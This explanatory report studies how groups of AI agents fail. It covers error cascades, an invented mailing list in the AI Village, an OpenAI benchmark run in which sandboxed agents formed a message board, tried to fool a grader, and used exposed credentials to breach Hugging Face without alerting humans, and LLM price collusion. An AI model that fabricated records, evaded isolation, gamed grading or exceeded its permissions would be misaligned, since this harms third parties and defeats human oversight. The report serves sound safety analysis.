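A cascade starts when one agent's error becomes another agent's input. Suppose the records agent misreads a delivery of 100 boxes as 1,000. The approval agent approves a fraudulent invoice for 1,000 boxes because it matches the record, and the payment agent pays it because it was approved. Both later agents act correctly on the input they receive, so the payment looks better supported than the original misreading. One agent doing all three jobs could make the same mistake, but in a group more agents may read the wrong number, and each one that uses it seems to confirm it.

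Even careful agents can do this, and the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed why in 1992. Suppose agents judge one after another whether a new supplier is genuine or fake, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each agent has its own piece of evidence, which is right 90% of the time, and sees the earlier agents' conclusions but not their evidence.

If the first two agents both answer "genuine", the third should too, even if its own evidence points to a fake, because the two earlier answers outweigh that evidence. The third would have answered "genuine" whatever it had found, so the fourth learns nothing from its answer and, like every later agent, repeats the first two.

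To find out how often this goes wrong, assume that an agent whose evidence contradicts a single earlier answer picks between the two at random. The first two agents are then

- both wrong with probability 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9/2) = 5.5%
- both right with probability 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1/2) = 85.5%
- split with probability 9%, in which case their answers cancel out and the next two agents start afresh.

The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 5.5 / (5.5 + 85.5), or about 6%. That is better than one agent's 10%, but much worse than the 0.86% for a majority of five agents judging independently. Adding a thousand more agents to the end of the line wouldn't help, since they would all repeat what they had heard.

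The problem arises because the agents pass on their conclusions without their evidence. If they passed on both, later agents could still see the third agent's contrary finding and combine it with their own. That is another reason for the payment company's agents to pass on the source of each bank account number, as on the form for new suppliers.

### How shared facts drift

A warning can also get lost as agents pass information along, without any of them making a clear mistake. For example, an agent notes that a supplier's account number came from an email and that nobody has confirmed it. A summary the next day records only that the number changed on 3 March. A week later, another summary lists it as the current account. Each summary is accurate enough on its own, but both omit that the number is unconfirmed.

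Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how information is lost as agents pass on summaries. Within one session, an agent often notices when something doesn't fit and checks its log of actions. After enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given. If something is missing, an agent may invent a plausible explanation, which others then document and build on.

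If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a warning, the chance that the warning survives five summaries is 0.8^5, or 33%. The odds are the same if one agent writes all five, so drift can happen without a group. But an agent working alone wrote the original note and may still have the log. In a group, the agent that relies on the fact may not know who first wrote it, or that it ever came with a warning.

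### The list of 93 people

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described a 2025 case in which AI agents searched for 93 invented contacts. A misread handoff, a cascade and drift all contributed to the search. It happened in the AI Village, a public project in which AI Digest lets agents pursue a goal for about two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. Their goal that spring was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By the time of the event, the agents ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

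According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 was in charge of finding a venue and had already invented a budget and a phone. It then invented the mailing list and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, and the empty file then seemed to confirm that the list existed.

The search lasted four days, despite the corrections from humans. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and found the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues it had written to. After that, the agents accepted that there had been no list. The event went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests.

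The false list lasted because the agents had written it down. AI Digest says that o3 invented things more often than the other agents, which tended to believe it and store what it said in their memories. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, quotes an organiser telling the agents that sign-ups they thought they had lost were also imaginary. He wrote that one agent had probably made up the sign-ups and that all the agents had then recorded them. A model wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, so its other details, such as o3 reporting digital fingerprints of files that didn't exist, are less certain.

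The failed assumption was that a record is evidence of something outside the agent that made it. The owner of a single agent at least knows that its notes may repeat its mistakes. In the Village, a chat message, a file and four memories looked like six sources, but they all came from one fabrication.

On its own, o3 could have invented the list, saved it to memory and searched for it for days, but it wouldn't have had a file made by someone else to confirm the story. The organisers would also have had only one memory to correct. If a correction makes each agent drop a false belief half the time, independently of the others, all four agents drop it together only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Any agent that keeps the belief can then bring it up in the chat again.

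True information didn't spread nearly as well. Gemini made some good pictures for the story and emailed one to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest says it is still working out why only some information enters the agents' shared memory. So an owner can't assume that a group that spreads errors will also spread corrections.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The four agents in the Village were meant to talk to one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart found a way to talk, and about 700 of them attacked another company.

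OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. It found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group.

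The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning.

The sandboxes shared only a store from which the agents installed software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible left a note there asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

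Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. The paper on ExploitGym led them to expect a grader that would read their records and fail anyone who took a shortcut. OpenAI had set up no such grader, so they could have just submitted the string. But an agent stops when it submits its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. The agent that started the board told a newcomer about the strict grader as if it were a fact. As with the 93 contacts, everyone on the board believed in the grader though nobody had seen it, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it.

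The search for clues about this grader led to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent confirmed that it worked, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The agents reached parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

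Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

### Why isolation failed

OpenAI had planned to run tens of thousands of single-agent systems, assuming that agents in separate sandboxes would stay separate, but it ended up with a large multi-agent system. METR writes that the agents could post messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install software, so someone checking one agent's permissions would have had little reason to object. The agents could communicate because so many of them had that access to the same store.

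Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. In the first note OpenAI describes, from 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a file it couldn't reach. The agents didn't need to exploit any weakness to leave these notes, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the store.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI staff traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI then replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents weren't aware of the board or of what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed, and failed to act on, several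 warnings.

The agents started messaging each other again within a day or two after their messages were erased. OpenAI trains its models to work with helper agents through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to unofficial channels. In training, agents sometimes found each other's notes and gained from cooperating, which reinforced the behaviour. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier board existed. An owner who clears a shared file can therefore expect agents with the same training to start again.

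Stopping an agent didn't end its influence either. The agent that started the board was running out of budget when a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave its notes to the new one, which went on to direct work by hundreds of other agents.

### Authority that nobody granted

No person had put that newcomer in charge. It posted hundreds of assignments, and METR estimates it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. METR says agents may have treated such messages as instructions.

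The agents also invented controls much like a company's. They named owners for shared resources, posted holds, and gave one another vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The controls sometimes worked. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

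But these controls mostly protected the project. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as approval. Another found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to try them because the board had posted no hold. Neither asked whether OpenAI would allow it. A veto can only limit authority that an agent already has, and these agents had none over Hugging Face.

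Many of them recognised this, often writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part. Another wrote that the task was impossible and "peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others reported their concerns to the message board instead.

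METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that they made errors and may have described the behaviour too charitably. The number of messages is much more reliable than any count of motives. For example, the analysis found that 97 of 100 agents joined partly to learn about the grader and 21 partly to help their peers, but METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

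### What one agent could have done

An agent working alone could have started the same way, by trying to cheat on an impossible task. In May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its environment because it couldn't open some linked files. Another used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Individual agents also made the main discoveries in July. The agent that found the credentials also found the first way into the servers, though it seems to have been looking for credentials because another agent had asked.

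Agents ran experiments that a lone agent could not have learned from, because the experiment would end the agent running it. They wanted to see how grading worked, but grading begins only after an agent has finished, so some left behind small programs that would report to the board after they had stopped. Others risked ruining their own tasks to test an idea for the other agents. Coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises.

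This is the clearest failure of the second kind. Limits on each agent's time and budget normally restrict what it can find out. On the board, an agent's last act could help hundreds of others, so those limits no longer restricted what the group could learn. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report of groups that take over shared infrastructure or acquire abilities that no member has and no principal sanctioned, and OpenAI's agents did some of both.

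The attack itself is harder to classify. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but says this is hard to know without further experiments. It also says some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader in the period METR studied. Nobody has published a comparison in which one agent gets the same total budget as the 1,200 and no message board. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that a single agent might have broken into Hugging Face, but probably not as fast, and the attack would have ended when that agent stopped.

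In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the Hugging Face attack was closer to collusion than to miscoordination, because the agents cooperated when their owner needed them not to. The Village's problem was miscoordination, since everyone wanted the agents to cooperate and they did it badly. Better communication would have helped the Village's agents, but it would have made things worse at OpenAI.

### How often it happens

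Neither case shows how often such failures happen. The AI Village is one group of four agents, in a public project that attracts attention when something odd happens. One of its models made things up unusually often, and all four models are now old. Nobody counted the facts that the agents passed on correctly.

The Hugging Face case has much larger numbers, but its 1,200 agents were reading the same board, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. Outsiders can't work out what share of agents joined, because OpenAI has said only that it launched tens of thousands.

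OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its products use. When it later tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, on one kind of task, and it has an interest in the incident being rare.

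The messaging seems more common than the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. Most of these boards presumably led to nothing worse than shared answers, but nobody has published a count.

The payment company's agents have tasks they can complete and no reason to break into anything, so they are more likely to repeat the Village's mistake than OpenAI's. The company can get a better estimate from its own files than from either case. It could take a month of records, trace a sample of supplier facts back to their original documents, and count the facts that have no source document. It could also count the notes agents left for each other that no task required.

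## What changes when the agents belong to different organisations?

The payment company can trace a supplier's details to their source because it owns every agent that handled them. It can also rewrite an agent's instructions, withdraw its keys or switch it off. Suppose the company adds a purchasing agent to order packaging from a supplier whose sales agent negotiates prices, confirms deliveries and sends invoices. The two companies' agents then form a multi-agent system that neither company can fully inspect or stop.

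### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the rules the agents' owners share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as the payment company did until now. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. They may write the rules together, or a marketplace may set them for everyone who trades there. In an open environment, there is no common authority, and the only shared rules are standards that some owners choose to adopt.

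An organisation that owns all the agents can trust them because it knows where they came from. In a federated system, the owners rely on the rules and on whoever enforces them. In an open environment, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems.

Agents within a single company can also have different owners. If the purchasing department and the treasurer each run their own agents and neither can overrule the other, those agents are closer to a federated system than to a singular one.

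A system's tier depends on where owners let their agents operate, and that can change without anyone deciding it should. Suppose the two companies trade through a marketplace, and the sales agent suggests continuing the negotiation on a messaging app. If the purchasing agent agrees, the marketplace's rules and monitoring no longer apply. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. They describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which planted instructions made an agent add a new chat connection and then take messages from an attacker's bot. The company can prevent this by using software to block every channel not on an approved list.

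### Who can still operate each control

| Control | One owner | Several owners with agreed rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The owner issues every identity | A shared registry ties each agent to its owner | Others can check an agent's identity only if its owner has adopted a standard they share |
| Permissions | The owner sets them all | Each owner sets its own agents' permissions, and the platform can limit what passes between them | Each owner controls only its own agents |
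| Logs | The owner can read them all | Each owner keeps its part, and the rules can require sharing | Each owner has only its own |
| Quorum | The owner picks the voters and counts the votes | The members agree who votes and who counts | Nobody can be sure how many separate voters there are |
| Veto | The owner can block any action | An owner can refuse to take part, and can block others if the rules say so | An owner can only refuse to take part |
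| Shutdown | The owner can stop every agent | Each owner can stop its own, and the platform can suspend the rest | Each owner can stop only its own |

The buyer keeps control of its own money. The bank still accepts only the payment agent's key, so the sales agent's effective authority over the account is limited to what it can get the buyer's agents to do.

The buyer no longer controls the supplier's sales agent. It doesn't know which model the supplier uses, what instructions the sales agent has, or whether that agent has passed the work to others. Ruan and Zhang point out that an owner can't constrain another party's agent through a prompt. The buyer also can't put the sales agent in its own test environment. It can test against a stand-in, such as a second copy of its purchasing agent, but the results depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the sales agent.

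Stopping an agent also achieves less, because the other company may already have acted on the agent's agreement. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent that may spend up to 20,000 dollars on servers. During several days of negotiation, its owner realises that the limit should have been 10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the goods.

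### Contract, verification and refusing to deal

A contract can restore some of the lost controls. The two companies could agree on a cooling-off period before large orders become binding, take part in joint tests, and tell each other when they change models. They should also define their terms. If "delivered" means "left our warehouse" to the sales agent and "arrived" to the purchasing agent, both can follow their instructions and the buyer will still pay for goods that haven't arrived. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before committing, so that people or software can compare the two statements.

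People enforce contracts slowly, after the harm, and only against a party they can find. Verification can work before any harm occurs. The supplier can sign the records of its agent's actions, and the two companies can combine their records in a log that neither can alter unnoticed. A signature proves that the supplier stands by the record, which helps in a dispute, but it doesn't prove that the boxes arrived, so the buyer has to confirm delivery at its own warehouse.

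Some cryptographic methods let an agent prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. A new customer's agent could show that the customer has enough money for an order without disclosing the balance.

When the buyer can neither agree terms with a seller nor check its claims, it can refuse to deal or limit how much it could lose. It might let its agent buy from unknown sellers only up to 200 euros, with payment on delivery. Or it could have the agent only compare catalogues and a person place the orders. With such restrictions, the buyer will sometimes turn away an honest seller with a better price.

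### Bargaining between agents

The buyer wants a low price and the supplier wants a high one, so each agent may gain by misleading the other. The sales agent might falsely claim that another customer has offered 12 euros a box. Game theorists call such unverified claims cheap talk. An agent with a profit target can arrive at this tactic without the supplier telling it to lie.

A more expensive trick is to behave well on small orders, then cheat on a large one. Suppose the supplier expects to make 50 euros on each of 100 future orders, or 5,000 euros in total. If the buyer pays 20,000 euros in advance for one large order, the supplier would gain more by keeping the money than by staying honest, leaving aside any lawsuit. The buyer can infer little about the large order from twenty perfect small ones, so it should pay on delivery or keep advance payments below what the supplier would lose by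 cheating.

The purchasing agent may also reveal too much. Privacy instructions don't reliably prevent leaks, and Reid and colleagues note that an agent can disclose a secret by explaining a decision. For example, an agent that says "I need approval for anything above 11 euros" gives away the buyer's position. The company could keep the maximum price in separate software that only accepts or rejects offers, but the sales agent could still work it out by raising its offer until the software refused. Limiting the number of offers would help.

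When agents from different organisations negotiate, the one with the more capable model may get the better deal. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents negotiated significantly better results with other agents. A small company with a cheap, less capable model could therefore repeatedly lose money on contracts even if no one breaks a rule.

### Fake voters

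Suppose seven companies keep a shared list of reliable suppliers, and each has one agent that votes on new entries. A fraudster could register several agents and use their votes to add himself to the list. This is called a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002.

Quorum rules depend on a limit on the number of malicious voters, and free registration removes it. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of ten voters can tolerate three fakes if the other seven are honest. A fourth fake brings the total to 11, but the rule then requires 13. The attacker can keep adding fakes at almost no cost, while the honest companies would have to recruit two honest members for each one.

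When organisations share a vote, one of them could gain extra votes by running more agents. A company that owns all the voters doesn't have this problem, because it issues their identities. Organisations that share a vote can solve much of it by giving each owner one vote, however many agents it runs. This requires a registry that ties every agent to a verified person or company. A determined fraudster could still set up several companies or hijack honest members' agents.

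Fake identities can also distort ratings. If three of the fraudster's agents report successful deals with a fourth, the fourth will look popular to a buyer that counts endorsements. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per known owner. Many owners may run several agents for innocent reasons, but a count of agents still reveals little about the number of independent opinions.

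### Prices that rise without an agreement

Suppose two packaging suppliers compete for the company's orders, and each lets an agent set its prices. Each agent learns that the other matches price rises instead of undercutting them, so both keep prices high. The company overpays on every order, although no agent has exceeded its permissions and every invoice matches its contract. Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers never discuss it.

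Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would behave this way. In each run, two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Before setting a price, an agent saw its costs, both sellers' recent prices, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

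In the version of the market where each unit costs 1 to make, a seller with price p₁ facing a competitor with price p₂ sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

From this formula one can calculate why high prices are both tempting and fragile.

| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22 each |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, 1.92 | 34 each |
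| One cuts to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 | 41 for the one that cuts, 20 for the other |

A seller that undercuts its competitor gains about 7 once, but loses more than 11 in every later period if the competitor responds by charging the competitive price permanently. So keeping the price high is worthwhile for any seller that values next period's profit at least about 40% as much as this period's.

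Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should focus on profit, while the other mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused set led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A supplier could easily write either set without thinking of collusion.

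To investigate the cause, the researchers reran early periods after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's price rose by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. Worry about price wars does seem to raise prices, but the effect is small enough that other causes may also contribute. Direct retaliation looked weak, since with the profit-focused instructions, a competitor's price cut of 1 euro was followed by a cut of only about 10 cents in the next period.

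Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, so they don't depend on an old model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), other agents colluded by dividing the market among themselves in a game where firms choose how much of several goods to produce.

Evidence also comes from real markets, though with older pricing programs. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

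### What makes the collusion break down

Fish and colleagues' main experiment gave two sellers the same model and instructions, a favourable setting for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, mostly using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to do so over a short one.

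| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older type of learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

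For the packaging buyer, inviting a third supplier might not help, but inviting five probably would. Two suppliers that use models of different sizes can still collude, because the smaller model tends to follow the larger one's prices. It is less clear whether using different kinds of pricing program prevents collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that it does, while Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high when firms used different algorithms.

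The way a supplier connects its agent to the market also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a new price each period after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Other agents worked from summaries and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, for many periods at a time. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who checked only each supplier's prompts and model could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

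Collecting sealed bids stops suppliers from seeing each other's current offers, but it isn't a sure way for the buyer to prevent collusion. Fish and colleagues found similar results in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Monitoring messages doesn't help when agents collude without sending any. A marketplace can look for prices that rise together, although a rise in the cost of cardboard would produce the same pattern.

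### The shared infrastructure so far

Some of the infrastructure that agents with different owners need already exists. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in 2024, connects agents to tools, and Google's A2A protocol, released in 2025, connects agents to one another. A common protocol lets a supplier's sales agent send an offer that a buyer's purchasing agent can read, but the buyer needs another way to check whether the sales agent represents the supplier.

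A verifiable credential could show which organisation an agent acts for and what it may agree to. It is a signed statement that anyone can check, such as "this agent acts for this supplier and may agree to orders up to 10,000 euros." Reid and colleagues judged in August 2026 that the technical standards for such credentials were mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issued them to agents. A trusted issuer is necessary because a credential signed by a fraudster would be useless.

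Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer doesn't know everyone who might rely on it. Current systems mostly use short expiry times, which are awkward for agents that run for months.

Payment companies are further along, since they already know the people and shops they serve. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders of two banks authorise an agent to buy things. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. These services confirm that a cardholder authorised an agent to pay, but not everything an agent may promise on a company's behalf.

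Registries where agents can find one another are at an earlier stage. MIT's Project NANDA is building one that several institutions would run together, with ratings for accuracy and punctuality. The ratings would come from other agents' reports, so they would need protection against fake identities. Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system for agents that both provided this protection and corrected for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism.

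According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body had taken on organising a trusted issuer for agent identities, or bringing platforms together to agree on how to halt a failure that spreads between them. It is also unclear who would be liable if one platform stopped everyone's agents over a false alarm. Large suppliers of agents may adopt incompatible identity systems, so two companies could both follow a standard and still be unable to check each other's agents.

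### Whether voluntary standards are enough

Voluntary standards can spread widely when adopting them is cheap and useful. Reid and colleagues give the example of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. Let's Encrypt made these certificates free and automatic, and they became nearly universal. Identity credentials for agents could spread the same way. If large buyers told their agents to ignore sellers without credentials, most sellers would have a good reason to get them.

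People also tend to follow rules they helped to write. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues on groups that shared a limited resource. The groups achieved 37% of the best possible return without communication, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties. In a later version with language-model agents, groups with agreements and penalties reached 100%, but groups that could only talk did badly.

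The penalties are hard to reproduce in an open environment, where a dishonest agent can leave and return under another name. Owners who limit their agents' use of shared resources may also lose out. If several companies' agents share a service with limited capacity, the company that limits its own use gets less work done and leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that the platform has to enforce limits in such cases, because voluntary restraint doesn't last.

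Considering who benefits from a standard partly resolves the disagreement. A supplier and a buyer both gain when the sales agent can prove whom it represents, so they may well adopt a common identity system without a law. Two suppliers whose agents keep prices high also gain, but at the buyer's expense, and neither has much reason to adopt a standard that would stop them. A marketplace can impose such a standard if it fears losing buyers, but it may also profit from high prices if it earns a percentage of each sale. Preventing collusion therefore probably requires a competition authority that can inspect how the agents work and penalise their owners.

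## Is authority safer in one agent or divided among several?

Since several agents can collude, misread one another and get around limits that would have held one agent, the payment company might wonder why it split up its original agent at all. The usual argument for dividing authority goes like this:

1. One agent with all the authority is a single point of failure.
2. Agents that each hold part of the authority check one another.
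3. So dividing authority lowers the risk.

A single agent is a single point of failure if someone steals its keys. Algithami points out that whoever holds a blockchain signing key controls the money, whereas a company can revoke an ordinary permission. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key, and the thefts are independent. With one key, the company has a 1% chance of losing control of its account. If it splits the signing power into three parts and requires two of them for a payment, the chance falls to 0.03%. But if it gives three agents a complete key each, the chance rises to about 3%.

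Dividing authority among agents protects the company only when a harmful action needs more than one agent, but that requirement also makes breakdowns more common. If three agents each work 99% of the time and every payment needs all three, payments can go through only about 97% of the time.

### Madison's rivals

James Madison defended the idea that divided powers check one another in *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He argued that rules alone wouldn't keep the branches of government within their powers. The members of each branch also needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and not to depend on the other branches for pay.

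The payment company can easily let its approval agent resist the payment agent by having software block any payment the approval agent hasn't approved. Giving the approval agent a motive to resist is harder. A senator loses power when the president takes over the senate's work, but the approval agent loses nothing if the payment agent takes over its job. The company also appoints every agent and writes all their instructions, and one developer may have trained them all. Left to themselves, agents have often cooperated when their owner needed them not to, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

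The company could create a rivalry by giving the agents opposing targets. It could score the payment agent on speed and the approval agent on the frauds it stops. The approval agent would then do best by refusing every invoice, so it also needs a penalty for blocking good ones. If a fraud costs 5,000 euros and a wrongly blocked invoice costs 10, the agent should refuse an invoice when its probability of fraud, p, satisfies

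p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × 10

which means when p is above about 0.2%. An agent that follows this rule is no longer anyone's rival, because it wants exactly what the company wants. And if the company could reliably make an agent want that, it could do the same for the payment agent and would have less need of a checker. Madison needed rivals because he couldn't rewrite politicians' goals. The company can try to rewrite its agents' goals, but it can't be sure that it has succeeded, which is a reason to keep a second agent even without any rivalry.

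Agents can catch each other's honest mistakes without being rivals. An approval agent that sees the warehouse's delivery note can notice a missing delivery whatever its goals, so for ordinary errors, separate evidence matters much more than separate interests. Rival interests matter when one agent is trying to get another to go along with something it shouldn't.

Madison also treated these checks as secondary to the government's dependence on the people, who could vote it out. The company has more control than Madison's voters did, because it can read its agents' records and replace any agent overnight. It can therefore manage with weak rivalry between its agents as long as its staff can tell when something has gone wrong.

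### The case for one agent

With one agent, there are no handoffs to misread. The records are in one place and in order, and the company can stop everything by switching off one program. The agent that pays an invoice has also read the email that introduced the supplier, so it has a chance of noticing that the same stranger sent both.

With a single agent, every step depends on one judgement. If the agent wrongly believes a supplier is genuine, that mistake affects the record, the approval and the payment. Anyone who takes over the agent also gains all its access, including to contract prices, suppliers' bank details and the key to the account.

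A company that uses one agent can still divide authority by letting an employee and the bank's software block the agent's payments. An agent, a person and a fixed program differ from one another far more than three language models do. The company can therefore choose how many agents to use separately from how many parties must agree to a payment.

### What direct comparisons found

There is now a good deal of evidence on the first of those decisions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. All the systems had the same tools and instructions and about the same total reasoning budget.

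In the independent groups, three agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the central groups, an orchestrator assigned work to three agents and combined the results. In the other groups, the agents either debated as equals or worked under an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Task | One agent | Central group | Independent group |
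|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office work with many tools | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Working from a command line | 34 | 28 | 35 |

Financial analysis suited groups of agents because the work splits naturally. One agent could read the regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the stone and craft a wall. A centrally coordinated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

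Adding agents lowered performance by only 0.3% on average across all tasks and kinds of group, but central groups used almost four times as many tokens as single agents. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that more agents tend to help when one agent completes fewer than about 45% of its tasks and to hurt when it completes more. The relationship behind this threshold is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. If the rule holds, one agent would be better for most companies, since few would let an agent handle payments if it failed more than half the time.

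Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and central groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The number of failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3 according to the paper. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent groups 63.0% and central groups 53.7%.

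In central groups, an orchestrator compared the agents' work, which reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents forgot an earlier fact in 8.3% of cases in these groups, compared with 24.1% in independent groups. But more coordination wasn't always better. Groups with both an orchestrator and direct discussion had a misunderstanding or conflict between agents in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in central groups.

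### Later tests and newer models

Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on the web tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 45% alone and 48% in the best of its four groups. That difference could easily be chance, since there were only about 100 tasks and the best of four results was picked. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%, so groups still helped some capable models on this kind of work.

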